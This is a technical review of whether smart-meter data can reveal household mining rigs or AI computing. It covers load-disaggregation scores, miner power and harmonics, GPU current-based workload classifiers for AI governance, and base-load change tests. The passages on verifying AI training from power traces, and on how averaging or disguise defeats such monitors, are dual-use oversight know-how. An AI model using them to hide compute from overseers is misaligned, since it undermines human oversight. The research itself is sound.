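| Electric heater | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 | – |
| Electric car | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Heat pump or convector heater | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| Dishwasher | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Desktop computer | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Kettle | – | – | – | 0.54 |

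The same appliance can be easy to find in one data set and hard in another. French water heaters mostly heat a tank for hours, while the Irish label also covered heaters that warm water on demand in short bursts. Electric heaters were easier to find with a full year of data, which always includes a winter. In Ireland, many of them only supplemented other heating. The dishwasher score was poor in the first French set, probably because that set had only 224 labelled records, compared with 2,846 in the second.

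The average score fell by almost 0.1 when readings were taken every 30 minutes instead of every minute, and Petralia and colleagues recommend that utilities record at least every 15 minutes. They also found that adding more homes usually helped more than using longer records from the same homes. A classifier trained on many homes is less likely to mistake one family's routine for the behaviour of an appliance, a similar problem to the one that makes pooled tests misleading.

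### Finding water heaters without training data

Belikov, Matheron and Sassi (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Aids in Signal Disaggregation*, found water heaters in half-hourly data by using the off-peak hours in French electricity contracts. Many French customers pay 25% to 30% less during eight off-peak hours a day, and a signal from the supplier can switch on the water heater when those hours begin. The method picks out periods of unusually high power in a home's readings, one week at a time. It keeps those that start exactly when the off-peak hours do, and reports a water heater if their power levels cluster somewhere between 0.8 and 5 kW.

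The water-heater detection method was applied to one month of data from about 5,000 customers of the energy consultancy Hello Watt, all with off-peak contracts. It flagged a water heater for 66.5% of the customers who had declared electric water heating and 17.7% of those who had declared gas. These figures are only rough estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, because some customers may have given the wrong answer and some heaters may not have been wired to the off-peak signal. Only 66% of Hello Watt's customers with electric water heating had an off-peak contract, so if the sample is typical, the method would find a heater for about 44% of all its customers with electric water heating.

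Belikov and colleagues could compare the method with a sensor in only one home. In that home, the method identified the half-hours when the heater was running with 97.0% precision and 84.9% recall. Nearly all the errors occurred at the end of a heating period, when the heater ran for only part of the half-hour.

In *Unsupervised Disaggregation of Water Heater Load from Smart Meter Data Processing*, Zufferey, Valverde and Hug (2021) detected water heaters without relying on a tariff. They counted how often a home's power fell into each 200 W band above 2 kW. A water heater always draws about the same power, so one band has a much higher count than the others. The method then looks for jumps in power of that size. If the meter records reactive power, the method discards any that coincide with a jump in reactive power, because a water heater draws none.

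The test used three homes in San José, Costa Rica. Where the method detected the heater at all, its F1 score for the periods when the heater was on averaged 85%. Whether it did so depended on how long the heater usually ran:

| Heater | Typical run | Longest interval at which the method found it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 kW | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 6 kW | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 kW | 28 minutes | 15 minutes |

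A three-minute run of a 6 kW heater averages only 1.2 kW over 15 minutes, below the 2 kW where the search begins. In 30-minute data, even the third heater no longer stood out. The French method works at that resolution because a full tank takes between 1.5 and 5 hours to heat.

Neither method would identify a mining rig correctly. Zufferey and colleagues discard anything that stays on for more than two hours. The French method misses a rig that runs day and night, because the rig does not switch on when the cheaper off-peak hours begin. If the owner ran a 2 kW rig only during those hours, the method would probably mistake it for a water heater.

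### Electric cars, heat pumps and air conditioning

Electric cars are not easy to find reliably, even though they are large loads that charge for hours. *Electric Vehicle Identification from Behind Smart Meter Data* (Kamoona, Song and colleagues, 2025) used half-hourly data from 1,245 homes in Victoria, Australia, 139 of which had an electric car. The researchers trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct a week of readings, using only homes without an electric car. Their method flagged a new home if the network reconstructed its readings badly.

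This approach needs no recordings of its target load, which would be useful for detecting mining rigs. In the test, it flagged 102 of the 139 homes with a car and 48 of the 332 without one, a recall of 73% and a false-positive rate of 14%. Its precision was 68%, but almost 30% of the test homes had a car. If only 1% did, precision would be about 5%. The method also flags any unusual electricity use, whatever the cause. One wrongly flagged home had very variable use, while the network easily reconstructed a home with smooth use, so a computer that draws constant power might not stand out.

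Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Uncovering Residential PV–EV Co-Adoption from Smart-Meter Data*, report better figures for Victoria. Their neural network used three weeks of half-hourly data at a time to detect electric-car charging in unseen homes without solar panels, with a recall of 0.836 and a precision of 0.828. However, they had no data from the chargers, so they labelled a three-week period as containing charging if the home's power rose in a charging-like way on at least three days, for example by 1.2 kW or more in the late evening. The scores therefore measure how well the network reproduced this rule. Zheng and Wang acknowledge that the rule may also have counted pool heaters, water heaters, and room heating or cooling as charging.

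In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, Irish researchers Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty. They found apparent car charging in 283 of 2,968 homes (9.5%) but had no record of which homes had an electric car. Their rules count as charging any block of at least 5 kW, and any overnight block between 1.2 and 5 kW whose power hardly varies. A second stage then removes unusual cases. A mining rig that ran only at night could easily satisfy the overnight rule.

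Heat pumps are recognisable mainly because their electricity use changes with the weather. *Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) reports that homes with heat pumps used more electricity in cold weather, relative to a model's predictions, than homes with gas heating. Distinguishing a heat pump from another electric heater is harder (macro-F1 was 0.65 in the French data) because both use the most electricity in winter. Air conditioning should be recognisable in the same way in summer, but none of these studies measured how reliably a detector could find it.

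### What makes a load findable

Loads remain visible in half-hourly averages if they are large compared with the rest of the home's use and run for longer than one interval. Identifying them usually requires another clue, such as a start time set by a tariff or a link to the weather. A large mining rig would be visible, since it may draw more than 1 kW and run for months. But it does not have to run on a tariff's schedule, and its computing does not depend on the weather, so it lacks the clues that identify water heaters and heat pumps.

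A model that has a mining rig on its list of appliances may also assign energy to a rig in a home that has none. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues saw this kind of error when they ran a factorial hidden Markov model on half-hourly data from a British home with neither an electric car nor electric water heating. The model assigned energy to both, which accounted for about 60% of its total error.

### Computers in the data sets

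Computers are among the harder appliances to recognise in half-hourly data. The best macro-F1 scores for deciding whether a home had a desktop computer were between 0.57 and 0.62. In the Irish data, where 47% of the test homes had one, a score of 0.62 means classifying roughly six in ten homes correctly, if the errors fall equally on both groups. Homes with a desktop computer may also differ in other ways, such as having more residents, and some of the small advantage over a coin toss could come from those differences rather than from the computer's electricity use.

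The score of 0.74 in REFIT is for a different task, detecting whether the computer was switched on that day, and each run tested only two homes. The score also depends on the computer being off on some days, because a home whose computer never switched off would provide no "off" days for comparison.

Nanjundamurthy and colleagues estimated the use of consumer electronics by asking residents what they owned and multiplying the number of devices by typical consumption. They did not try to detect computers in their half-hourly data. In one Irish home, the full system's estimates of the share of electricity used by each of nine categories differed from those in the supplier's app by an average of 3.17 percentage points. The average difference was 3.34 points using only the questionnaire and 18.08 using only the meter readings. The app's figures were also estimates, so this is weak evidence about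 accuracy, but it shows that the system depended heavily on the residents' answers, and someone hiding a computer would presumably not declare it.

Few data sets include separate measurements of computers. REFIT does, but in the Irish and French sets the only evidence of a computer is a resident's answer to a questionnaire. Newer collections often focus on loads that matter more to the grid. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026), for instance, marks which meters serve water heaters, heat pumps and car chargers. Cost is one reason for the shortage. According to *Few Labels are all you need* (2025), measuring individual appliances in a few dozen homes costs several hundred thousand euros.

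None of the 13 tasks set by Petralia and colleagues involves detecting a mining rig or a machine running AI workloads. The Irish recordings ended in January 2011 and REFIT's in 2015, long before people ran large AI models at home. A few residents may have been mining cryptocurrency, but the questionnaires would at best have recorded the equipment as a desktop computer. It is unclear whether any public household data set contains a labelled mining rig or AI machine. The scores for detecting desktops are a poor guide to how well these machines could be detected, because an ordinary desktop usually draws much less power and runs for only part of the day.

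## What computing equipment looks like electrically

Household data sets contain few labelled computers, so the best evidence about how computers use electricity comes from measuring the equipment itself. A computing load might be identifiable from meter data by how much power it draws, how steady that power is, how it starts up, or how its current differs from a heater's.

### How much power it draws

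The same computer can draw very different amounts of power depending on its work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, connected a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card to a smart plug, which measured its power at the socket every second. The computer drew 48 W when idle. In 13 ordinary tests, including AI training, mining and rendering, its power was roughly

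socket power = 0.97 × graphics card's power + 76 W

with a typical error of 38 W. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists a rated power of 360 W for the RTX 5080, so the whole computer would draw about 425 W with the card at that level.

The larger RTX 5090 is rated at 575 W. SlashGear's *How Much Power The Nvidia RTX 5090 Can Actually Pull* reports that the card averaged 559 W in a test with a demanding game. A whole computer with this card can draw more than 800 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *What sort of power supply do you actually need*. Someone running AI models at home might want two cards, but Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123* warns that a pair may need more power than a traditional power supply can provide.

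The figures for ASIC miners, which do nothing but mine, come from older models. Wheeler, Bowers and colleagues measured ten Antminer S9 units in *A Power Quality and Load Analysis of a Cryptocurrency Mine* (2018). Hajiaghapour-Moghimi, Heydari Tafreshi and colleagues give the rating of the S9i in *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads' High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid* (2024). The S9i is a 2018 model that was still the most common miner in Iran when they wrote. The average machine on the Bitcoin network did about three times as much computing with the same energy, so neither model is a good guide to how much power a current miner draws.

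| Equipment | Power | Energy per 15-minute reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an RTX 5080, idle | 48 W | 0.012 kWh | Measured by Rahman and Tajdari |
| Same desktop, card at its rated power | About 425 W | 0.106 kWh | Calculated from the formula above |
| RTX 5090 card alone, running a game | 559 W | 0.140 kWh | Measurement reported by SlashGear |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090, heavily loaded | 800 W or more | 0.200 kWh or more | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
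| Two RTX 5090 cards, without the rest of the computer | 1,150 W | 0.288 kWh | Twice the rated power |
| Antminer S9i | 1,350 W | 0.338 kWh | Rating given by Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues |
| Antminer S9 | About 1,590 W | 0.398 kWh | Measured by Wheeler and colleagues |

The loaded RTX 5080 desktop would add about 35% to the average American household's electricity use if it ran all day. One Antminer S9 running all day would more than double the household's use, while an idle desktop would add only 4%. A laptop usually draws tens of watts, so it would be hard to notice even if it were always on.

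### How steady the load is

Mining produces an unusually flat load. Wheeler and colleagues recorded their ten miners every 15 minutes for three days. The power per miner never exceeded about 1.59 kW, and it stayed above 1.49 kW in 98% of the 288 readings. The remaining readings, about five, came from start-up. Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues monitored a single Antminer S9j for a week and also found nearly constant power, day and night.

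In *Detection of bitcoin miners*, a discussion among users of the Sense home energy monitor, an owner of several Antminer S9s reports that their power still rises and falls slightly with fan speed as the room temperature changes. This is one owner's experience, but it suggests that a miner's power might rise a little in warm weather, when an electric heater's would fall.

The owner also describes a distinctive start, in which the miner tests its chips and gradually brings its fans up to speed over about four minutes. But the monitor never identified the miners, even after the owner restarted them one at a time, and it counted their power as "always on". Another user explained that the monitor looks for changes lasting less than a second.

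A 15-minute meter would lose this start-up pattern for a different reason. Suppose a 1,590 W miner starts at the beginning of an interval and its power rises steadily for four minutes. It averages half its full power during the rise, so the average for the interval is

(4 × 795 + 11 × 1,590) ÷ 15 = 1,378 W

A 1,590 W heater that switches on two minutes into the 15-minute interval produces the same average as the miner. From the next interval onwards, both loads read 1,590 W. One-minute readings would show the miner's gradual rise in power, but only when it starts up, which is rare for a miner that runs for months.

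AI work can draw power less steadily than mining. Training can keep a graphics card busy for days, but a model that answers one person's questions leaves the card idle between requests. Rahman and Tajdari used the share of idle time as one sign of inference, which means running an already trained model. In a home, inference could look much like ordinary computer use.

### Power factor

Power factor is real power divided by apparent power, which is voltage multiplied by current. A kettle has a power factor of almost 1. Hart's example refrigerator draws 250 W of real power and 200 VAR of reactive power, so its apparent power is √(250² + 200²), or 320 volt-amperes, and its power factor is 0.78.

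The miners' power factor was much closer to the kettle's. Wheeler and colleagues recorded a value between 0.994 and 0.995 in 99.3% of their readings, with lower values only during start-up. The power factor was also "leading", meaning the current peaks slightly before the voltage. In a conventional motor, the current peaks after the voltage, so a meter that recorded reactive power and its direction could distinguish a miner from a refrigerator or pool pump with such a motor.

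A heater would be harder to rule out. Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues measured about 300 VAR of leading reactive power from their miner, whereas a plain heater produces almost none. But other electronic devices can also produce leading reactive power, and a home's total combines the reactive power of all its devices, including motors. Ordinary interval data does not include reactive power.

### Harmonics and the mine measurements

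A heater draws a smooth wave of current that follows the voltage. Computers run on low-voltage direct current, so they need a power supply to convert the mains. A simple power supply charges a capacitor near the peak of each voltage wave and draws its current in short pulses. These pulses are equivalent to a smooth wave at the mains frequency plus a series of harmonics. On a 60 Hz supply, the third harmonic is at 180 Hz and the fifth at 300 Hz.

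Total harmonic distortion (THD) combines the harmonics into one figure, where I₁ is the current at the mains frequency and I₂, I₃ and so on are the harmonic currents:

THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) ÷ I₁

For the Antminers, Wheeler and colleagues found a third harmonic of 7.97%, a fifth of 4.23%, a seventh of 2.17% and a ninth of 1.78% of the main current. These four alone give a THD of about 9.4%. The third harmonic contributes most because it is the largest, and its share grows because the formula squares each current.

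The researchers then calculated a whole mine's effect on the grid. Their model had 36 transformers, each supplying up to 1,302 miners, plus cooling fans. At the largest size, a load of about 79 megavolt-amperes, THD was 9.0%, above the 5% limit in the American engineering standard they used. A common type of transformer winding would trap the third and ninth harmonics and reduce THD to 4.7%. A sensor on the far side of such a transformer would therefore not detect the miners' largest harmonic.

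Only the ten miners were measured, and the calculation assumes that thousands would behave the same way. *A Comparative Power Quality Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining Loads* supports this assumption, since its measurements at a working mine were consistent with earlier test data. The miner in the study by Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues also exceeded the limits, by 9% for the third harmonic and 11% for total distortion.

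Some smart meters sample fast enough to measure these harmonics. Measuring a frequency requires more than two samples per cycle, so 32,000 samples a second are enough to measure frequencies up to almost 16,000 Hz. The highest harmonic in the mine calculation, the 34th, is only 2,040 Hz. But the utility's 15-minute readings don't show the harmonics.

### The Turkish field tests

Utilities could use harmonics to find mines, according to Gül, in *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems*. The proposal relies on the neutral wire in a three-phase supply, where three live wires carry currents a third of a cycle apart and share one neutral wire for the return. If the loads on the live wires are equal, the currents at the mains frequency cancel in the neutral wire, but the third harmonics add up:

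Mains frequency: I₁ sin(θ) + I₁ sin(θ − 120°) + I₁ sin(θ − 240°) = 0

Third harmonic: I₃ sin(3θ) + I₃ sin(3θ − 360°) + I₃ sin(3θ − 720°) = 3 × I₃ sin(3θ)

In a three-phase supply, the currents in the three live wires are a third of a mains cycle apart. The third harmonic completes three cycles in each mains cycle, so that delay is one full cycle of the harmonic. The three harmonic currents therefore rise and fall together, and they add up in the neutral wire. If the three loads were equal and each had a third harmonic of 8%, the neutral wire would carry a third-harmonic current equal to 24% of the main current in one live wire.

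Gül tested this on a group of ten ordinary computer towers and a group of forty, each group with a server. In the neutral wire, the third harmonic was larger than the current at the mains frequency in the group of ten, and even more dominant in the group of forty. Nothing distinctive appeared in the live wires. Dindar and Gül proposed the same method in a 2021 journal article, *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*.

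These tests show that many computers together produce the expected pattern, but they do not show that a utility could find miners this way. The researchers knew where the computers were and did not run the method on a range of other buildings, so the false-positive rate is unknown. They also did not measure any mining rigs. Gül acknowledges that a strong third harmonic in the neutral wire does not always come from computers, and recommends using it only to decide which premises to investigate further.

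The method is even less suitable for homes. American homes normally have no three-phase supply. In homes that do, a single computer uses only one of the live wires, so nothing cancels in the neutral wire and the third harmonic does not stand out. A 240 V miner in an American home would probably be connected between two live wires, as the Antminers were in the test by Wheeler and colleagues, and would put no current into the neutral wire.

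### Why other electronics look similar

Computers and miners use switched-mode power supplies, which switch current on and off thousands of times a second to produce the voltage the electronics need. These supplies produce harmonics, and so do televisions, phone chargers, LED lamps and many other household devices, which contain the same kind of supply. Gül compared the harmonics of various devices and found no significant feature that set computers apart.

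Computers also differ in their power supplies. Some supplies include a circuit that makes the current follow the voltage more closely, which raises the power factor and reduces harmonics. Gül reports that manufacturers often leave this circuit out of computer supplies to save money. The Antminers' power factor of 0.994 suggests that their supplies included it, so a room full of computer towers may not represent a mine well. Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues also cite a study in which an optimised mining rig disturbed the electricity supply less than a cluster of personal computers did.

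High-frequency electrical noise might also help identify computing equipment. In an earlier experiment that Gül describes, a computer tower raised the noise on the wiring by as much as 55 decibels, compared with 20 for a monitor and 15 for a laptop charger. But the experiment covered frequencies from 30,000 Hz to 50 million Hz, too high for even a meter taking 32,000 samples a second to measure.

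### Recognising AI training at the chip

Sensors on or next to a chip can identify the kind of computing quite reliably. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters built into Nvidia graphics chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, and used them to train and test a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. On runs the forest had not been trained on, it classified 30-second recordings as AI training or other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the AI training recordings and mislabeled 3.1% of the others as AI training.

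A household meter cannot read most of these counters. The researchers also measured one computer's power at the socket, but only to check the power counter, not to identify what the computer was running. Power alone would be much less informative, because a busy chip can draw similar power whether it is training a model or mining cryptocurrency.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured only current, using a probe clamped around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and taking 10 million samples a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the optimizer update, the step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The current becomes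 quieter during this step, probably because the step depends more on memory speed than on computing speed.

Accuracy changed little when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. That is close to the 32,000 a second that some smart meters take, so sampling speed may not be the main obstacle to a similar measurement at the meter. But the probe was next to the chip, while a household meter is on the other side of the computer's power supply, which smooths the current. The meter also measures every other appliance in the home. The study did not test whether the pattern would still be detectable at the meter.

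A third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), built a detector without using examples of AI training. It recorded an H200 GPU's current about 200,000 times a second while the GPU was idle or running inference, the only permitted work. The detector learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

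This approach depends on a complete list of what the machine is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A data-centre operator can declare its workloads in advance, but people at home may start a new game or program at any time, and the detector could flag each one.

### The training cycle in data-centre power

The cycle that Kimpson and colleagues look for in a data centre's total power is much slower. It arises because the chips in a large training run compute at the same time and then exchange their results. Power falls by about 30% during the exchange and rises again when computing resumes. In the simulations, the cycle repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, or about once a second.

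Finding the cycle is harder than looking for one fixed frequency, because a slow or overheated chip can delay all the others. The method therefore follows the frequency as it changes:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the sequence is as strong as possible without large jumps.

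The score for a sequence is

V = (1/36) × [ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here kⱼ is the number of the frequency chosen in frame *j*, counting from the lowest, and Lⱼ(kⱼ) is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median in that frame. Moving to the neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the score, so the method changes frequency only if the new one is strong enough to offset this. It reports training if the best sequence scores more than about 0.91. Only 1% of simulated recordings exceeded this threshold when inference replaced the main training run.

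With a meter taking 20 readings a second, the method detected every unconcealed run when the typical frequency drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz. Operators can sometimes reduce detection by disguising the work, but this usually makes training slower or less efficient.

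The method detects a regular cycle, whatever its cause. In a related test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not involve training a model, including a repeating non-AI calculation and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers each mislabelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and had no recordings from a real data centre to check it against.

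### What averaging removes

The simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second and average the power over no more than half a second. The method still detected 94% of runs with a half-second window and 20 readings a second, but only 32% with a one-second window.

The formula for averaging explains the drop. If a cycle repeats *f* times a second and each reading averages the power over τ seconds, the share of the cycle's amplitude that remains is

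|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

where the angle is in radians. For a 1 Hz cycle and a half-second window, πfτ is π/2, so the share is 1 ÷ (π/2), or 64%. A one-second window contains exactly one full cycle. The high and low parts cancel, and nothing remains.

| Averaging window | Share of a cycle at or very near 1 Hz that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 1 second | About 0% |
| 1 minute | At most 0.53% |
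| 15 minutes | At most 0.035% |
| 30 minutes | At most 0.018% |

A 15-minute window contains 900 cycles at exactly 1 Hz, which also cancel completely. At a slightly higher frequency, 900.5 cycles fit into the window, and the extra half-cycle leaves a remainder. The sine is then 1, and the share is 1 ÷ (900.5π), or about 0.035%.

If a computer's power swings 100 W above and below its average once a second, averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 0.035 W of that swing. A meter that records whole watt-hours can register changes in 15-minute average power only in steps of 4 W, so it would not record the swing. Readings taken every 15 minutes also could not show the cycle's true frequency, because they can only represent cycles that last at least half an hour.

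Meters that calculate power once a second would also lose most of the pattern. To look for it, software inside the meter would need power averaged over half a second or less.

Even then, a home computer might not produce the data-centre cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, the chip's power draw varied by only about 0.4% around 370 W, or roughly 1.5 W. A single chip does not have to stop to exchange results with others, so it does not show the deep drop in power. The chip's power controller also produced a variation every two to three seconds whenever the load changed over time, which could be mistaken for a training cycle.

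Slower patterns, such as DiLoCo's occasional pauses to exchange updates, would still be visible after averaging. Suppose a home machine drew 800 W but fell to 100 W for five minutes every two hours while it waited for an update. If the whole pause fell within one 15-minute interval, that reading would be 567 W, and the drop would be easy to see in a home where little else was drawing power. But a dehumidifier or a heater with a thermostat can also switch off for a few minutes at fairly regular intervals.

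## Finding a load that runs all the time

A computer may run for months without switching off, which raises every meter reading from the day it starts. A search of interval data can look for this lasting rise in a home's base load and ignore individual appliances. This means estimating the base load every night, removing the effect of the weather, testing for a step increase, and comparing the home with others. The main example below is a machine that draws a steady 450 W in a home with a base load of 200 W.

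### Estimating the base load

With 15-minute data, the hours from midnight to 5 a.m. give 20 readings. If the lowest is 0.05 kWh, the base load is 200 W. Averaging the lowest four readings is safer because a single faulty reading then matters less.

A steady load is easier to find at night, when people use little else. Parshall found the same effect further up the grid, at a meter carrying about 1 MW. During the day, ordinary loads produced steps of 30 to 53 kW, large enough to hide a 26 kW training site switching on. At night, the site's step would be seven to eight times the background noise.

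Estimates of base load depend heavily on how it is defined. In *Further Analysis of the Household Electricity Survey*, Palmer, Terry and Kane (2013) examined 250 English homes monitored in 2010 and 2011. The homes' power averaged just over 200 W overnight, but their individual lowest hours averaged only 112 W in summer and 108 W in winter.

Delforge, Schmidt and Schmidt (2015), in *Home Idle Load*, took the lowest hourly reading that recurred often in each month and averaged it over a year. *A Hybrid ICT-Solution for Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2016) finds the load that a home exceeds 90% of the time at each outdoor temperature, and uses the lowest of these. Both methods give a stable figure but react slowly. If a machine starts running on the 10th, for example, the nine earlier nights still set that month's minimum. A nightly estimate shows the added load the next morning but varies more.

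All of these estimates include some loads that are not constant. Delforge and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of their figure to appliances, such as refrigerators, that switch on and off often enough to affect even the hour of lowest use.

A load that runs all the time is easiest to see when nobody is home, because cooking and most lighting stop, leaving the refrigerator, devices on standby and anything that runs unattended. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023), from Hello Watt, describes a method for finding periods in half-hourly data when the residents are away.

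### Removing the effect of the weather

Heating and air conditioning can change a home's power by more than the machine does. Perez, Cetin and colleagues (2017), in *Development and analysis of residential change-point models from smart meter data*, measured air conditioning separately in 45 homes in Austin, Texas. Its daily average power was close to zero up to a certain outdoor temperature and then rose in a straight line:

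air-conditioning power = b × max(0, T − T₀)

Here T is the outdoor temperature. The starting temperature T₀ averaged 19.8 °C, and the slope b was typically 0.08 kW per degree. At that slope, a day 5.6 °C warmer adds 450 W, as much as the machine draws.

A similar equation for the base load needs a second term for electric heating:

m(d) = a + b × max(0, T(d) − T₀) + c × max(0, T₁ − T(d)) + r(d)

On night *d*, m is the base load and T is the outdoor temperature. The constant a is the base load in mild weather, and c is the rise in power for each degree that T falls below T₁, the temperature at which heating starts. The part of the base load that the weather does not explain is r, and the power drawn by a new computer should appear there.

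The constants have to come from a period before the one being tested. Otherwise, if someone starts a machine in October, the regression may attribute the rise in electricity use to colder nights.

Some of the weather's effect always remains. In Austin, temperature explained 79% of the variation in air-conditioning power on average, and between 57% and 94% in individual homes. At 79%, the standard deviation of the unexplained part is 46% of the original. Results would probably be worse with only the home's total power. In *Advances in Machine-Learning Based Disaggregation of Building Heating Loads*, Lien, Najafi and Rajasekharan found few studies that separated heating from other loads using readings as infrequent as a smart meter's. They recommend including earlier temperatures in the model, which makes sense because a building takes time to cool.

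### Testing for a lasting step

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard test for a lasting change. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, gives this formula for detecting a rise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the difference between tonight's base load and the home's usual level, divided by the home's ordinary night-to-night standard deviation. The allowance k stops small variations from accumulating. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

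Suppose one home's base load has a night-to-night standard deviation of 60 W after the weather correction. This is an assumption, because published figures mostly describe differences between homes. The machine's 450 W then raises the base load by 450 ÷ 60, or 7.5 standard deviations. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Night | Base load | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 W | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 260 W | 1.0 | 0.5 |
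| 3 | 200 W | 0 | 0 |
| 4, machine running | 650 W | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 5, machine running | 620 W | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| 6, machine running | 680 W | 8.0 | 21.0 |

The alarm comes on the machine's first night, but a heater left on for one night would also trigger it. Limiting z to 2 prevents a single night from triggering the alarm. Each night with the machine then adds 1.5, and the alarm comes on the fourth night. Even if the home's standard deviation were 150 W, the machine would raise the load 3 standard deviations above normal, and the alarm would usually come within about a week.

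The test can also find much smaller loads. A new 60 W device would not stand out on any one night, but it would add an average of 0.5 a night and trigger an alarm after about ten nights. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the size of the shift the user wants to find. For a 450 W machine, k would be 3.75, so the test would mostly ignore rises below 225 W.

If the nights were independent and normally distributed, k = 0.5 and h = 5 would give one false alarm per home about every 930 nights, or more than 1,000 a night across a million homes. The real rate would probably be higher, because a guest who stays for a week raises the base load on seven nights in a row.

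There is some evidence that such tests work on household data. Vivancos, Buswell and colleagues (2020), in *The application of quality control charts for identifying changes*, used a related method to look for changes in one family's activities over two years, and found 78% of them. But results from one home are weak evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms elsewhere.

British engineers tried change detection on many more homes, to help a network operator find vulnerable customers. Hodgins, Chippendale and Nelson (2022), in *VENICE WP2*, could not get readings from households known to be vulnerable, so they added artificial changes to other homes' records. Wadsworth (2023), in *VENICE WP2c Modelling Approach & Findings*, continued the work with half-hourly data from 5,691 homes. The original model compared each half-hourly reading with the usual range for that time, and occasional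 high readings from appliances such as washing machines caused false detections. Wadsworth therefore removed these peaks and compared the whole day's shape with the home's typical days.

Researchers could test a search for computing in the same way, by adding 450 W to real records from some date onwards. This would measure recall fairly well, but it would not show how many homes have a similar rise for another reason.

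Such rises may be common. Palmer and colleagues found that three of 26 English homes monitored for up to a year abruptly reduced their night-time lighting in August or September. A household that went back to using more lighting at night would produce a lasting rise without any new equipment.

### Comparing with other homes

A home's past electricity use doesn't help if the machine was already running when the records began, and it is a poor guide after new residents move in. Analysts then have to compare the home with others, which is much harder.

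Suppose base loads differ between homes with a standard deviation of 300 W. The 450 W machine would then put an otherwise average home only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If base loads followed a normal distribution, 6.7% of homes without such a machine would have a base load at least that high.

Measured base loads are less spread out in the middle but have a long upper tail. Among 2,750 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, Delforge and colleagues found a median base load of 185 W. The middle half of homes fell between 119 W and 282 W, and 1.3% were at 1,000 W or more. The machine would raise the median home's base load to 635 W. A log-normal curve (a common choice for skewed data) fitted to the quartiles puts about 3% of homes above 635 W already. The real share is probably higher, because the same curve puts only 0.4% of homes above 1,000 W, compared with the 1.3% measured.

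Other samples give different results. Sense's *Always On Energy in U.S. Homes* (2018) covers 4,271 homes whose owners had bought the company's energy monitor. It gives a typical base load of 350 W, with 106 W for the lowest tenth of homes and 1,570 W for the highest tenth. These customers may own more electronics than most people, but a base load of 800 W would not be unusual among them.

Comparing only similar homes helps somewhat. In the Bay Area, base load correlated with floor area at 0.59, with the number of residents at 0.22 and with the age of the home at −0.10. Allowing for floor area would reduce the assumed standard deviation from 300 W to about 240 W, so the machine would be 1.9 standard deviations above expectation instead of 1.5. The equipment people own matters more, but the utility rarely knows what they have. One 5,000-square-foot home in the Sense data had a base load of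 52 W, while a home less than half that size had a base load of 1,231 W.

Similar homes are more useful for identifying changes that affect all of them. If base loads rise across a neighbourhood in the same week, the weather or a holiday is a more likely cause than a computer. Subtracting the neighbours' average change before testing for a step would remove much of this effect.

### A larger miner and a machine used only at night

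The table shows the same calculation, with the same assumed standard deviations, for a 3.5 kW miner and for a 450 W machine that runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

| Machine | Rise in night-time base load | Compared with the home's own past (60 W) | Compared with other homes (300 W) | Energy in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 W, all day | 450 W | 7.5 standard deviations | 1.5 | 324 kWh |
| 450 W, night only | 450 W | 7.5 | 1.5 | 108 kWh |
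| 3.5 kW miner, all day | 3,500 W | 58 | 11.7 | 2,520 kWh |

The miner would stand out even without history. It would raise the base load of a median Bay Area home to almost 3.7 kW, while only 1.3% of homes there have a base load of at least 1 kW.

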